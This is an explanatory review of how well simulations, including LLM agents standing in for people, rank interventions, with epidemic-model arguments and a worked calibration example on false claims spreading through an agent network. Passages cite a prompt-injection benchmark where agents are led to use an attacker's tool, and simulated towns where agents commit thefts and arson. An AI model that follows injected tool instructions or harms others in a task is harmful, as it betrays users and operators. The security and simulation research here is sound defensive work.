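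In the game-building experiment, changing the model also had more visible effects than changing how the agents were organized. Assigning teams or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the finished games, which were all poor. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents left most of their proposed code changes unmerged, while agents running newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding other agents' files, but Sonnet 5 agents did so even though they worked on the same files.

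An intervention's effect can also change direction. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) tested a set of governance rules on medical administration tasks. With frontier models, the rules raised scores by 16 percentage points on prior authorization, the task of deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. With a 35-billion-parameter model, they lowered scores on that task by 11 points but raised scores on another by 8. The rules had no effect on two very small models that could barely do the tasks.

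Mixing models adds another difficulty. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten LLM agents in each of several simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same rules, jobs and starting resources but ran on different models. All ten agents survived in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, none survived in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns, and three survived in a town that mixed the four models.

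There were no thefts, assaults or arson in the Claude town, so a defense against these crimes would have had an effect size of zero there. In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated throughout the 15 days. The published figures come from one representative run of each version, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed the same general pattern. They also found that agents running on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran on that model, so measuring each model separately would not be enough to calibrate a simulation of a mixed population.

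## LLM agents as stand-ins for people: predicted and measured experiments

Researchers have measured the effects of many interventions on people, so they can check a simulation of people against many known results. In this work, LLM agents simulate people instead of being simulated themselves, and the simulations don't use simple rules.

### Predicting 67 marketing tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some customers a new version of a page and others the old one, then compares their behavior. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) tried to predict the results of 67 past comparisons on a large shopping site. Each one tested a change to the text, images or layout of marketing material, and the outcome was the share of customers who clicked.

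For each test, they simulated 1,000 real customers who had taken part. They gave a general-purpose language model each customer's profile and a description of the page, and it predicted whether that customer would click. They did this for both versions of the page, in random order. Using the same simulated customers for both versions avoided chance differences between two groups and cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.4.

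The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of the median real effect. When the researchers classified each result as launch, reject or inconclusive, the simulation matched the real test 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

The simulation predicted the right direction in 70 percent of the tests, compared with 57 percent for always predicting an improvement. Rerunning the real experiments would have reproduced the original direction only about 69 percent of the time, because most effects were small and the measurements were noisy. The simulation seems about as good as a second experiment at predicting the original direction. But its score has a standard error of 6 points, half the difference between the 57 and 69 percent benchmarks, and it tended to predict improvements, which raises the score when most measured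 effects are positive.

A second measure, sign overlap, takes confidence into account. If the real data give a 90 percent probability that the new version is better and the simulation gives 60 percent, the overlap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The average overlap was 0.70. In the conference version of the paper, Hut and Masoero compared this with a floor of 0.50 and concluded that the simulation captured the direction of effects. The later version withdraws that conclusion, because a forecast of 50 percent for every test would have scored 0.75.

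Hut and Masoero split the total error into two parts:

- Approximation error is the difference between the true effect and the effect the simulation would predict if it included every customer in the test.
- Subsampling error arises because the simulation includes only 1,000 of them.

Adding agents reduces only the second part. To reduce the first, the researchers simulated how customers behaved before each test, when everyone saw the old version, and compared the result with what those customers had done. The agents clicked too often, so the researchers fitted a curve that converts simulated clicking into realistic clicking and applied it to the simulated test. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, after subtracting the noise in the real measurements, so the typical error fell by a factor of about nine.

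This correction uses no measured effects. If every simulated answer is yes or no, it multiplies a test's effect by a single number, which can shrink the effect but not correct a wrong direction. Since most real effects were small, much of the improvement could come from moving the estimates toward zero. The direction scores measure only whether the simulation can rank one new version against one old one.

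### Right order and wrong size in survey experiments

The evidence that LLMs can get the order right and the sizes wrong is stronger for survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), GPT-4's predictions for a large set of US experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured average effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, but low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

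*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) had people and simulated versions of them complete the same five experiments. The simulations overstated the effects by median factors of 4.9 to 8.2, depending on the information they were given about each person. Yet for four of the five kinds of simulation, the correlation with the real effects was between 0.91 and 0.94. With only five experiments, a simulation may achieve a correlation this high just by separating strong effects from weak ones. The experiments also measured different outcomes, so comparing their effects does not rank interventions on a single outcome.

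*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares GPT-4's predictions with a forecast that no intervention has any effect, using 156 comparisons from 51 survey experiments. GPT-4's squared error was only 10 percent lower than that of the zero forecast. It was 66 percent lower after the researchers rescaled each experiment's predictions using a slope estimated from the other experiments. Since rescaling hardly changes the order of the predictions, the original predictions already contained useful information about relative effects, even though their scale was wrong.

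GPT-4's prediction counted as equivalent to the human effect in 58 of the 156 comparisons, but the zero forecast was also equivalent in 42 of those 58, so those 42 matches are weak evidence of GPT-4's accuracy. The other 16 are better evidence, since a simulation that ignored the interventions would have produced fewer than two such cases by chance.

Simulated effects can also be too small. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate an experiment in which Americans learned how many of their compatriots support fighting global warming. The information shifted real participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports that raw LLM output recovered 39 percent of the human effect in headline tests from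 the news site Upworthy. A scale factor learned from experiments in which the LLM overreacts would shrink these predictions further below the measured effects.

A simulated population can also be realistic but predict effects poorly. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with three LLMs and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The realism of the simulated answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the predicted effects, and choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the predictions less accurate.

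### Four ways to promote news on a social platform

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* ranks four interventions by engagement with verified news. The 13,835 simulated agents ran on GPT-4o mini and could like, comment, repost or follow. All four interventions replaced ordinary posts in each feed with news. One also moved the news posts to the first and third positions, and another displayed them as posts by celebrities.

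| Change to the feed | News actions per step | Effect size | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.027 | – | 1.1% |
| Two news posts | 0.227 | 0.200 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts shown as from celebrities | 0.347 | 0.320 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts | 0.363 | 0.336 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts near the top | 1.618 | 1.591 | 40.8% |

The researchers compared the effect of adding news with the results of a field experiment that steered YouTube's recommendations toward news. In that experiment, each percentage-point increase in news's share of recommendations raised its share of what people watched by 1.36 points. The corresponding increase in news's share of the agents' actions was 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. This is a close match, although watching a YouTube video differs from liking or reposting on a simulated Twitter.

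The field experiment cannot validate the ranking because it measured only one of the interventions. The researchers know of no comparable human study of the other two, which are moving news up the feed and attributing it to celebrities. The order of the middle two in the ranking also depends on which outcome is measured, since four news posts produced slightly more news actions than two celebrity posts but a smaller share of all actions.

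The first-place ranking of moving news up is uncertain for another reason. In the unaltered feed, 70 percent of the agents' actions concerned the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People also favor the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while an LLM receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning. If the other effects are accurate, moving news up would still rank first unless the simulation overstated its effect by a factor of more than 4.7, but errors of that size do occur in simulations of people.

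### Why a simulated ranking is coarser than it looks

LLMs often exaggerate effects, so a common proposal is to use them only for comparisons, such as which of many interventions works best. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) agree that this is less risky than relying on the effect sizes, but argue that the resulting ranking is coarser than it appears. Many effects in social science are small, so even a slight bias in the simulation can change their order.

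Suppose four messages raise vaccination rates by 1, 2, 3 and 8 percentage points. A simulation doubles every effect and adds a different error to each, of up to 3 points in either direction. The simulated effect of the best message is then between 13 and 19 points, and none of the others can exceed 9. The simulation therefore always ranks the best message first, but it can put the other three in any order.

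Hullman and colleagues cite a study that simulated social situations such as bargaining and auctions. The LLM correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were smaller effects. To measure how coarse the rankings are in a given field, Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish the simulated results that guided their choices alongside the eventual human results.

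Two studies of groups allow a rough check of simulations against experiments. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments. One of them varied whether a policy's results were described as lives saved or lives lost. The simulated effects had the right direction in five of six comparisons involving groups. Random guessing would get at least five right 11 percent of the time.

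Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma on networks. Each player had four neighbors on a grid, or between 2 and 16 on an irregular network. The links either stayed fixed or changed every round. The researchers tested nine LLMs, which cooperated at very different rates, and used a version of Llama 4 because it best matched people on the fixed grid. The table shows how often players cooperated.

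| Network | People | LLM agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular, fixed links | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Irregular, changing links | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| Grid, changing links | 29.2% | 23.8% |

Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0.33. Someone using the simulation to maximize cooperation among people would choose the irregular network with changing links, where cooperation is 8.3 percentage points lower than under the best choice. Fixing the links of the irregular network raised cooperation among people and lowered it among the agents. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the example shows that a model chosen for its match in one setting can still rank the other settings incorrectly.

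### Combining simulated and real answers

Statistical calibration uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. It adjusts the estimate after the simulation has run, and leaves the simulation's parameters alone. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

estimate = *H* − λ(*P* − *Q*)

*H* is the average answer of the people in the human sample, *P* is the LLM's average prediction for those same people, and *Q* is its average prediction for a much larger sample from the same population. The weight λ depends on how well the LLM predicts individuals.

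Suppose 100 people give an average answer of 50, while the LLM predicts an average of 60 for them and 62 for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50 − (60 − 62) = 52. The LLM's 10-point overestimate affects both predictions, so it cancels out. The remaining difference suggests that the 100 people score about 2 points below the population. If the LLM cannot predict individual answers, the best λ is 0 and the estimate is the human average. To estimate an effect size, researchers calculate this estimate with and without the intervention and take the difference.

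The gain in precision depends on *r*, the correlation between predicted and real answers. With a very large simulated sample, the method improves precision as much as multiplying the number of people by 1/(1 − *r*²) would. That is equivalent to adding only 14 percent more people when *r* is 0.35, and to doubling the sample when *r* is 0.71. The gains so far have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

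This method needs human data on every intervention, so it cannot rank untested ones. Another method learns how LLM answers relate to human answers in past experiments and applies that relation to new ones. In the Upworthy data, a flexible correction of this kind eliminated the difference between simulated and human effects. Persson and colleagues show that such a correction is valid under two conditions. The LLM's answer, together with what is known about the person, must capture everything about how the intervention affects the real answer. The relation between LLM and human answers must also stay the same in the new setting. Nobody can fully verify this for a new intervention without collecting human data on it.

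### From simulated people to simulated AI agents

A stylized simulation of AI agents may also predict effects on the wrong scale. Researchers could correct the scale with measured effects from real model runs, much as Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's predictions. A forecast of zero effect would be a useful baseline for these simulations too, especially if most of the defenses do little.

However, an LLM agent may be able to predict how people will react to a message that nobody has tested, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including reports of experiments. A simple rule contains only the reactions its author put into it, which is why SWARM's scripted agents could not respond to a tax by improving their work. Although rescaling can shrink an exaggerated effect, it cannot correct one that the simulation wrongly sets to zero.

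Most of the human experiments measured individual responses to a message or a web page, so they did not test how errors accumulate when agents influence each other. The prisoner's dilemma experiment resembles that situation more closely than the marketing tests do.

Statistical calibration may help less with AI populations because the outcome of interest, such as the share of agents harmed, is measured once per run, so each run counts as one observation, like one person in a survey. If repeated runs of the same setup differ only by chance, a stylized simulation cannot predict which of them will go badly. The correlation *r* is then close to zero, and thousands of simulated runs add almost nothing to a few real ones. The method is more promising when the runs differ in ways that the simulation represents, such as the network or the position of the first compromised agent.

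## When the order of interventions survives a wrong model

GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments became much more accurate once researchers rescaled them, so GPT-4 had predicted the order of the effects better than their sizes. The Ebola and COVID-19 models showed a similar pattern. The table lists eight cases and the kind of comparison used in each.

| Case | Comparison | Order tested? | Did it hold? | Errors in size |
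|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Li and colleagues | 37 models with each other | Yes, five interventions | Mostly: funeral or community measures came first in 32 models | Caseloads without intervention ranged from 184 to 9,887 |
| COVID-19, *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* | 17 models with each other | Yes, four strategies | Mostly, for health outcomes | Single models tended to capture less than half of the combined uncertainty |
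| Household economy, Itkin | Simple rules with LLM agents, indirectly | No | – | A correlation of −0.66 against a published −0.619 |
| Governance rules, Aiersilan and Savitt | Scripted agents, with separate small tests of LLM agents | Only among scripted agents | Unknown for LLM agents | Unknown |
| Spreading claims, Xie and colleagues | Simple rules with LLM agents | No, the team refitted the rule for each defense | – | The fitted spread rate ran from 0.37 to 0.92 across networks |
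| Opinions, El and colleagues and Itkin | Simple rules with LLM agents | No | – | Group forecasts were about 25 points off in one setting |
| Sixteen positions, Qian | A smooth equation with LLM agents | Two levers at two starting points | Yes at one, a tie at the other | Predicted reductions of 8 and 71 percent, measured 0 and 100 |
| Marketing tests, Hut and Masoero | LLM agents with people | Only a new page against an old one | Right direction in 70 percent of 67 tests | The average error was several times the median real effect |

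Only the Ebola and COVID-19 studies checked a ranking of more than two interventions, and both checked it against another model. The main reason to trust a stylized simulation's ranking of defenses is therefore a mathematical argument that holds only under certain conditions.

### Why a distorted model can keep the order

Suppose every defense works by changing the same quantity, such as the share of harmful transmissions prevented, and a larger change always brings a larger benefit, both in the simulation and in reality. The defenses then rank in the same order in both, from the largest change to the smallest.

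A simulation preserves the order of interventions when the simulated effect is an increasing function of the real one. Such a function can double every effect, add 10 points to all of them, or shrink large effects more than small ones, but it cannot change their order. Kendall's tau is therefore 1 and top-choice regret is 0, whatever the calibration slope.

The basic epidemic model provides an example. Its final size, *z*, is the share of agents that the harm has reached by the end of the outbreak. If the outbreak starts with very few affected agents, *z* satisfies

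*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

*Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains the equation through the agents that escape. Over the whole outbreak, an agent faces an average of *Rz* contacts that would each be enough to affect it. The chance of facing none is e^(−*Rz*), which must equal the share that escapes, 1 − *z*. The equation can be solved by repeatedly substituting values of *z* into *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). With *R* = 3, a first guess of 0.9 gives 0.933, which in turn gives 0.939, and the values settle at 0.940.

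The argument also requires *z* to rise with *R*, a property that *Flow Redirection for Epidemic Reaction-DIffusion Control* (2022) calls crucial. Rearranging the equation shows why it holds:

*R* = −ln(1 − *z*)/*z* = 1 + *z*/2 + *z*²/3 + …

Every term after the first grows with *z*, so a larger outbreak always corresponds to a larger *R*. The first term also gives the threshold, because the equation has a positive solution for *z* only if *R* is above 1.

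The next table compares a defense that cuts spread by 30 percent with one that cuts it by 50 percent. The effects are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded shares.

| Starting *R* | Affected, no defense | Affected, 30% cut | Affected, 50% cut | Effect of 30% cut | Effect of 50% cut |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 94% | 82% | 58% | 12 | 36 |
| 1.6 | 64% | 21% | 0% | 44 | 64 |

The larger cut ranks first in both rows. But if a simulation uses an *R* of 1.6 and the real value is 3, it overstates the smaller cut's effect by a factor of 3.7 and the larger cut's by 1.8, so no single scale factor would correct both.

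The order can also stay the same when the model uses the wrong equation. If agents that recover can be affected again instead of staying immune, as in the rule that Xie and colleagues fitted, the share of affected agents settles at 1 − 1/*R* in the simplest version of the model. With *R* = 3, that share is 67 percent without a defense, 52 percent with the smaller cut and 33 percent with the larger one. The smaller cut therefore lowers the share by 14 points and the larger one by 33, which is the same order as before.

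Errors in timing need not matter either. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) derives the final-size equation for a model in which infectiousness varies over the course of an infection, and *R* alone still determines the final size. A simulation could therefore be wrong about how long an agent takes to pass on a false claim and still give the right final share, provided that *R* was correct.

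The Ebola models fit this account. Li and colleagues found that, in the eight models with both hospital and funeral stages, ranking the interventions by their influence on *R* gave the same order as ranking them by caseload. They conclude that researchers with only one model can rank interventions by their effect on *R*.

### How the order reverses

A wrong starting value of *R* affects every defense, so it doesn't change their order, but an error that affects only one defense can. Suppose the defense with the 50 percent cut works on only 40 percent of messages, perhaps because it cannot read the rest. Its overall cut is then 0.4 × 50, or 20 percent.

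When *R* starts at 1.6, this defense lowers it to 1.28 and leaves 40 percent of agents affected. That is a reduction of 24 points, compared with 44 for the supposedly weaker defense. Its effect is also smaller when *R* starts at 3, at 6 points compared with 12. It keeps its higher rank only if it works on more than 60 percent of messages. Li and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between community and funeral measures for Ebola when they varied the effectiveness of each.

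Defenses that block different routes add another source of error, because their ranking depends on how much harm travels by each route. A simulation might assign 60 percent of the harm to messages and 40 percent to shared files. A filter that stops half of the harmful messages would then reduce total spread by 30 percent, and a scanner that stops 60 percent of the harmful files would reduce it by 24 percent. If the true shares are the reverse, the filter achieves 20 percent and the scanner 36, so the scanner ranks first even though each tool blocks the same fraction of its route as in the simulation.

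Even a correctly calculated *R* can rank interventions wrongly when the population is divided. *Flow Redirection for Epidemic Reaction-DIffusion Control* reports that no general formula is known for getting the final size from *R* when an epidemic moves between connected places. In an extreme case, two halves of a population never communicate, and the harm starts in both. If *R* is 3 in one half and 1.2 in the other, the usual definition gives the whole population an *R* of 3.

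Lowering *R* from 3 to 2.5 in the faster half reduces the population's *R*, while lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 in the slower half leaves the population's *R* unchanged. Yet the first change spares only 2.4 percent of all agents and the second spares 15.7 percent. After the first change, the harm still reaches 89 percent of agents in the faster half, whereas after the second it no longer spreads in the slower half.

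A formula may also describe the wrong process. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the spectral radius to predict that a chain would be the most stable of three networks of LLM agents. Over 100 trials, the chain accumulated about twice as much error as the star and the mesh, and the predicted order was exactly backward (a rank correlation of −1). A random order of three networks would be exactly backward 1 time in 6, so the correlation is less informative than the mechanism.

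The paper attributes the reversal to new random errors that each agent adds. The spectral radius describes whether an existing error grows as agents pass it on, but it doesn't include these new errors. If four agents in a chain each add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 2. If four agents work separately with independent errors of the same size, averaging their results gives an error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

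### Flat, curved and missing responses

The order of interventions is sure to survive a wrong model only if the measured effect keeps rising as defenses get stronger. If the effect levels off, different defenses tie. In a simulation with an *R* of 1.6, cutting *R* by either 40 or 60 percent brings it below 1 and stops the outbreak, so both defenses reduce the final size by 64 percentage points. If the real *R* is 3, the reductions are 21 and 63 points. Someone who treated the tie as real and bought the weaker defense because it was cheaper could therefore get a reduction 42 points smaller. Ranking the defenses by their effect on *R* instead of on final size would have avoided this tie.

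A ceiling on a parameter can erase an order in the same way. Xie and colleagues used two formulas to fit spread rates to their four networks of LLM agents. Their preferred formula gave four distinct rates, but the alternative gave 0.39 for the mesh and 1.00, the highest possible value, for the other three.

When there is a threshold, an intervention's effect depends on whether it pushes the population across. In Qian's economy, the agents moved together when one payout overtook another, and Qian suggests judging an intervention by where the population ends up rather than by how strong the intervention is. A threshold alone can make larger and smaller doses of the same intervention tie, but it does not reverse their order. Two different interventions can swap ranks if the simulation is wrong about how far each one moves the population toward the threshold.

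An intervention's effect can rise and then fall as its setting increases. Among Aiersilan and Savitt's scripted agents, the circuit breaker worked best at a middle threshold, so ranking thresholds by strictness alone gives the wrong order. A simulation that misplaces the best setting can misrank the settings around it.

An intervention that has no effect in a simulation with fixed agents can have one when agents adapt. In the same study, charging agents for the harm they caused reduced toxicity only when they could adjust their standard for accepting interactions. Adding that adjustment also raised welfare by 137 percent at the full charge. The increasing-distortion argument does not cover this case. If several defenses have zero effect in a simulation because its agents cannot respond to them, we cannot infer their real order from the results.

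### Outcomes that include a cost

Changing the outcome used to rank interventions can reverse their order, as it did in the COVID-19 study. Less obviously, when one outcome combines a benefit with a drawback, the order depends on how large each one is.

Suppose the two defenses achieve their cuts by randomly discarding 30 and 50 percent of all messages, including harmless ones. The operator wants as many messages as possible to reach agents that the harm never affects, so the outcome to maximize is the share of messages delivered multiplied by the share of agents unaffected.

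| Starting *R* | No defense | Discard 30% | Discard 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 21% |
| 1.6 | 36% | 56% | 50% |

When *R* is 3, the larger cut protects enough additional agents to justify discarding more messages. When *R* is 1.6, the smaller cut already protects most agents, and the harm from discarding more messages outweighs the benefit. A simulation with the wrong *R* would still rank the defenses correctly by the number of agents affected, but it would lead this operator to choose the wrong one.

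### How much error a ranking can absorb

Most simulations probably have both a distortion shared by all defenses and smaller errors specific to each. Suppose a simulation multiplies every effect by *k* and then adds an error of at most *e* in either direction. At worst, the error lowers the better defense's result by *e* and raises the other's by *e*, so the simulation ranks the two correctly if their true effects differ by more than 2*e*/*k*. For example, if it doubles every effect and the specific errors are at most 3 points, it correctly ranks any two defenses whose true effects differ by more than 3 points. It may misrank defenses with smaller differences.

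In a simulation that runs for many rounds, *e* can grow. Itkin proves a limit on this growth for surrogates. Let ε be the largest error the surrogate makes in one round, and let *L* be the largest factor by which a round can multiply an error that already exists. After *T* rounds, the total error is at most

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1))

With an ε of 0.01 and eight rounds, this limit is 0.02 if *L* is 0.5, 0.08 if *L* is 1, and 0.49 if *L* is 1.5. If the real outcomes of two defenses differ by 0.20, the model is guaranteed to rank them correctly in the first two cases, because twice the limit is 0.04 or 0.16. There is no guarantee in the third case, although the order may still be right if the errors for both defenses have the same sign.

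Rankings are most doubtful where agents strongly reinforce each other's behavior. A surrogate can make larger errors in each round without changing the ranking when agents settle down quickly than when they are close to a tipping point.

### Why an order needs fewer runs

Random variation can also put two defenses in the wrong order, but it takes fewer runs to find out which is better than to measure by how much. Engineers use this fact in ordinal optimization, which ranks designs first and leaves precise estimates for later. *Ordinal optimization of DEDS* (Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili, 1992) proposed the method for systems such as factories and communication networks. According to *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, the order converges exponentially, faster than the estimates do.

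Suppose two defenses differ by 0.05 in the share of agents harmed, and the result of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.15. With *n* independent runs of each defense, the standard error of the measured difference is

0.15 × √(2/*n*)

With 40 runs of each intervention, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.034, or two-thirds of the true difference. The true difference is 1.49 standard errors above zero, so if the measured difference is normally distributed, it has the correct sign 93 percent of the time. Its size is still very uncertain. If the measured difference were 0.05, its 95 percent interval would run from −0.016 to 0.116.

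| Runs of each defense | Chance of the right order | Standard error as a share of the difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 77% | 134% |
| 40 | 93% | 67% |
| 160 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,800 | nearly 100% | 10% |

Increasing the runs of each defense from 40 to 160 halves the standard error and reduces the chance of ranking the defenses in the wrong order from 6.8 to 0.14 percent. Estimating the difference between them with a standard error of 10 percent of that difference takes 1,800 runs of each defense, 45 times as many as the 40 that usually give the right order.

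A longer list is harder to order completely, but the top choice can still be fairly reliable. If five defenses are spaced 0.05 apart, 40 runs of each put the best one first about 93 percent of the time but get the whole order right only about 74 percent of the time.

For very long lists, Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, recommend goal softening, which means selecting a group of designs that probably contains some good ones instead of looking for the single best. In their example of 1,000 designs, the apparent best is often unlikely to be the true best when the measurements are noisy, but the chance that at least one of the apparent top 50 belongs to the true top 50 can be close to 100 percent.

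Much of that success comes from the easier goal. A random selection of 50 of the 1,000 designs would include at least one of the true top 50 about 93 percent of the time. With five defenses, a random selection of two would include at least one of the best two 70 percent of the time, so a shortlist needs a stricter test when there are few candidates.

Distributing runs unevenly among the candidates can also reduce the number needed. In *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, Li and Gao (2022) study two algorithms that divide a fixed number of runs to improve the chance of finding the best candidate. They prove that, when the variances are known, both algorithms approach the correct choice at the fastest possible rate. The result also holds for the expected opportunity cost, the average top-choice regret. The usual allocation rule gives more runs to the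 leading candidate's closest rivals. With equal noise, a rival 0.05 behind the leader receives nine times as many runs as one 0.15 behind.

These calculations assume that averages roughly follow a bell curve, which can be a poor assumption near a threshold. In three of Qian's combinations, only one run in eight reached the target. If the true chance is 1 in 8, a set of eight runs will include no run that reaches the target 34 percent of the time.

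More runs also do not reduce bias. Suppose the better defense is ahead by 0.05 in reality, but a mistake in the simulation's rules puts it 0.02 behind. With the same noise as before, 40 simulated runs of each defense give the right order 28 percent of the time, and only by chance. With 160 runs, the figure falls to 12 percent, and with 1,800 it is almost zero. Extra runs make the wrong order more likely, and only measurements of the real agents can expose the mistake.

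## How to calibrate a stylized simulation against real model runs

Running a stylized simulation more times cannot correct a wrong rule, so the simulation needs measurements from real LLM agents. Testing every defense in a full population of those agents would make the simulation unnecessary. Researchers can instead take most of the measurements in small trials and save the expensive full runs for checking predictions. The steps of this procedure come from separate studies, none of which carried out all of it. Most of them used only LLM agents and did not compare them with simple rules.

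The steps use one invented example. A company has a very large network of LLM agents. Each agent passes its work to four others, and a false claim can spread with the work. The company is considering three defenses: a filter that checks incoming messages, a limit of three recipients per agent, and an added instruction to verify claims.

### Fix the decision and the outcome

The company first writes down the decision it will use the simulation to make, because a correct ranking of defenses is enough to choose one but not to declare the network safe enough to switch on. Larooij and Törnberg likewise judge a simulation of people by the outcome or mechanism it is meant to inform.

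The main outcome is the share of agents that end up relying on the false claim. The company should also count unfinished tasks, because a defense can stop the claim by preventing agents from doing their work. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found this problem in a benchmark of 400 cases that test whether an LLM agent will use an attacker's tool. A warning wrapped around the task lowered the attack success rate against Mistral-Nemo-12B, a small open model, by about 26 percentage points. In 69 percent of the attacks that the warning stopped, the agent had made no tool calls.

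Failed runs should be counted separately from valid ones. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0 percent, the same score that perfectly secure agents would get.

The outcome also needs room to rise or fall. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes trial runs of a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. When the prompt told agents to maximize their earnings, contributions stayed near zero, so no rule could have reduced them much further. The researchers switched to a neutral prompt before testing rules.

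### Tie each defense to a parameter

Next, the company names the parameter that each defense changes. The filter and the instruction lower the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and the limit lowers the number of contacts. A defense that changes no parameter would have no effect in the simulation, whatever it does in reality.

The simulation also needs parameters for side effects. Baumann and Starnini found that an agent's response can depend on how many contacts it has, so the limit could raise the adoption rate. An increase from 30 to 40 percent would cancel the benefit, because three contacts at 40 percent produce as many adoptions as four at 30 percent. The company should measure the adoption rate under the limit instead of assuming it stays the same.

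### Measure in small paired trials

A small trial exposes one real agent to the false claim and records whether the agent adopts it. If agents adopt the claim in 60 of 200 trials, the estimated adoption rate is 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.032 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.24 to 0.36.

The company then repeats the same 200 exposures with each defense, keeping the task, the message and the order of the agent's tools unchanged. With the filter, 30 of the 60 agents that had adopted the claim no longer do, while 6 others adopt it by chance. Adoption falls from 60 to 36 of 200, or by 40 percent.

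With pairing, the 95 percent interval for this cut is 23 to 53 percent, compared with 14 to 58 percent for two unrelated sets of 200 exposures. With the instruction, 14 agents stop adopting the claim and 8 start, which is a cut of 10 percent, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The limit shows no effect on the adoption rate in the trials, so its cut is 25 percent by design.

These trials measure the effects actually achieved, whereas the Ebola models relied on assumed values. Each trial also needs only a few model calls, far fewer than a full run.

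### How much results change in a rerun

Some of the difference between two sets of trials comes from details nobody meant to test. Bounite and Iklassov ran identical cases twice on two Google models accessed over the internet. The result changed in 13.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The tests also ran open models on a server that always gave the same answer to the same input. Even there, changing a random number in the test program changed up to 17 percent of an agent's results, because the number determined the order in which the agent saw its tools. Most of these changes canceled out, so the attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points.

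Five points is still as large as the effect of some defenses. For example, repeating the user's task after every tool result appeared to lower the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one random seed and by 1.8 with another. Bounite and Iklassov then tested the agent with and without this defense under the same eight tool orders. The defense lowered the rate under all eight, by 4.8 points on average (*p* = 0.016). A fixed order would have made the results repeatable but not representative. Sorting the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised the same agent's rate by 19 points, because the benchmark's naming style put the attacker's tool first.

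Reruns can also help the company decide whether to spend on new situations or on repeating old ones. If every exposure had the same 30 percent chance of adoption, a rerun would change the result in 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If only 10 percent change, most situations almost always or almost never lead to adoption. The company would then learn more from new situations, and the simulation should give agents different chances of adoption.

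### A precise parameter can leave the size unknown

In the simplest model, R is the adoption rate multiplied by the number of contacts. With four contacts, the interval for the adoption rate gives an R between 0.95 and 1.45. The next table shows the final share of agents affected, calculated from the basic epidemic model's equation.

| Adoption rate | Starting R | No defense | Instruction | Limit | Filter |
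|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.24 | 0.95 | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 31% | 14% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 0.36 | 1.45 | 55% | 43% | 16% | near 0% |

Without a defense, the claim may therefore reach almost none of the agents or more than half of them. Although the company measured adoption with reasonable care, the filter's benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 55 percentage points. Narrowing R to between 1.15 and 1.25 would take about 5,200 exposures, and the predicted share of agents reached would still range from 25 to 37 percent.

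The order of the defenses is more secure, because they tie in some rows but never reverse. The filter has the largest effect on R, followed by the limit and then the instruction. Errors in the measured cuts could still change this order, since the interval for the filter's cut includes 25 percent, which is the limit's cut.

### Test whether agents choose independently

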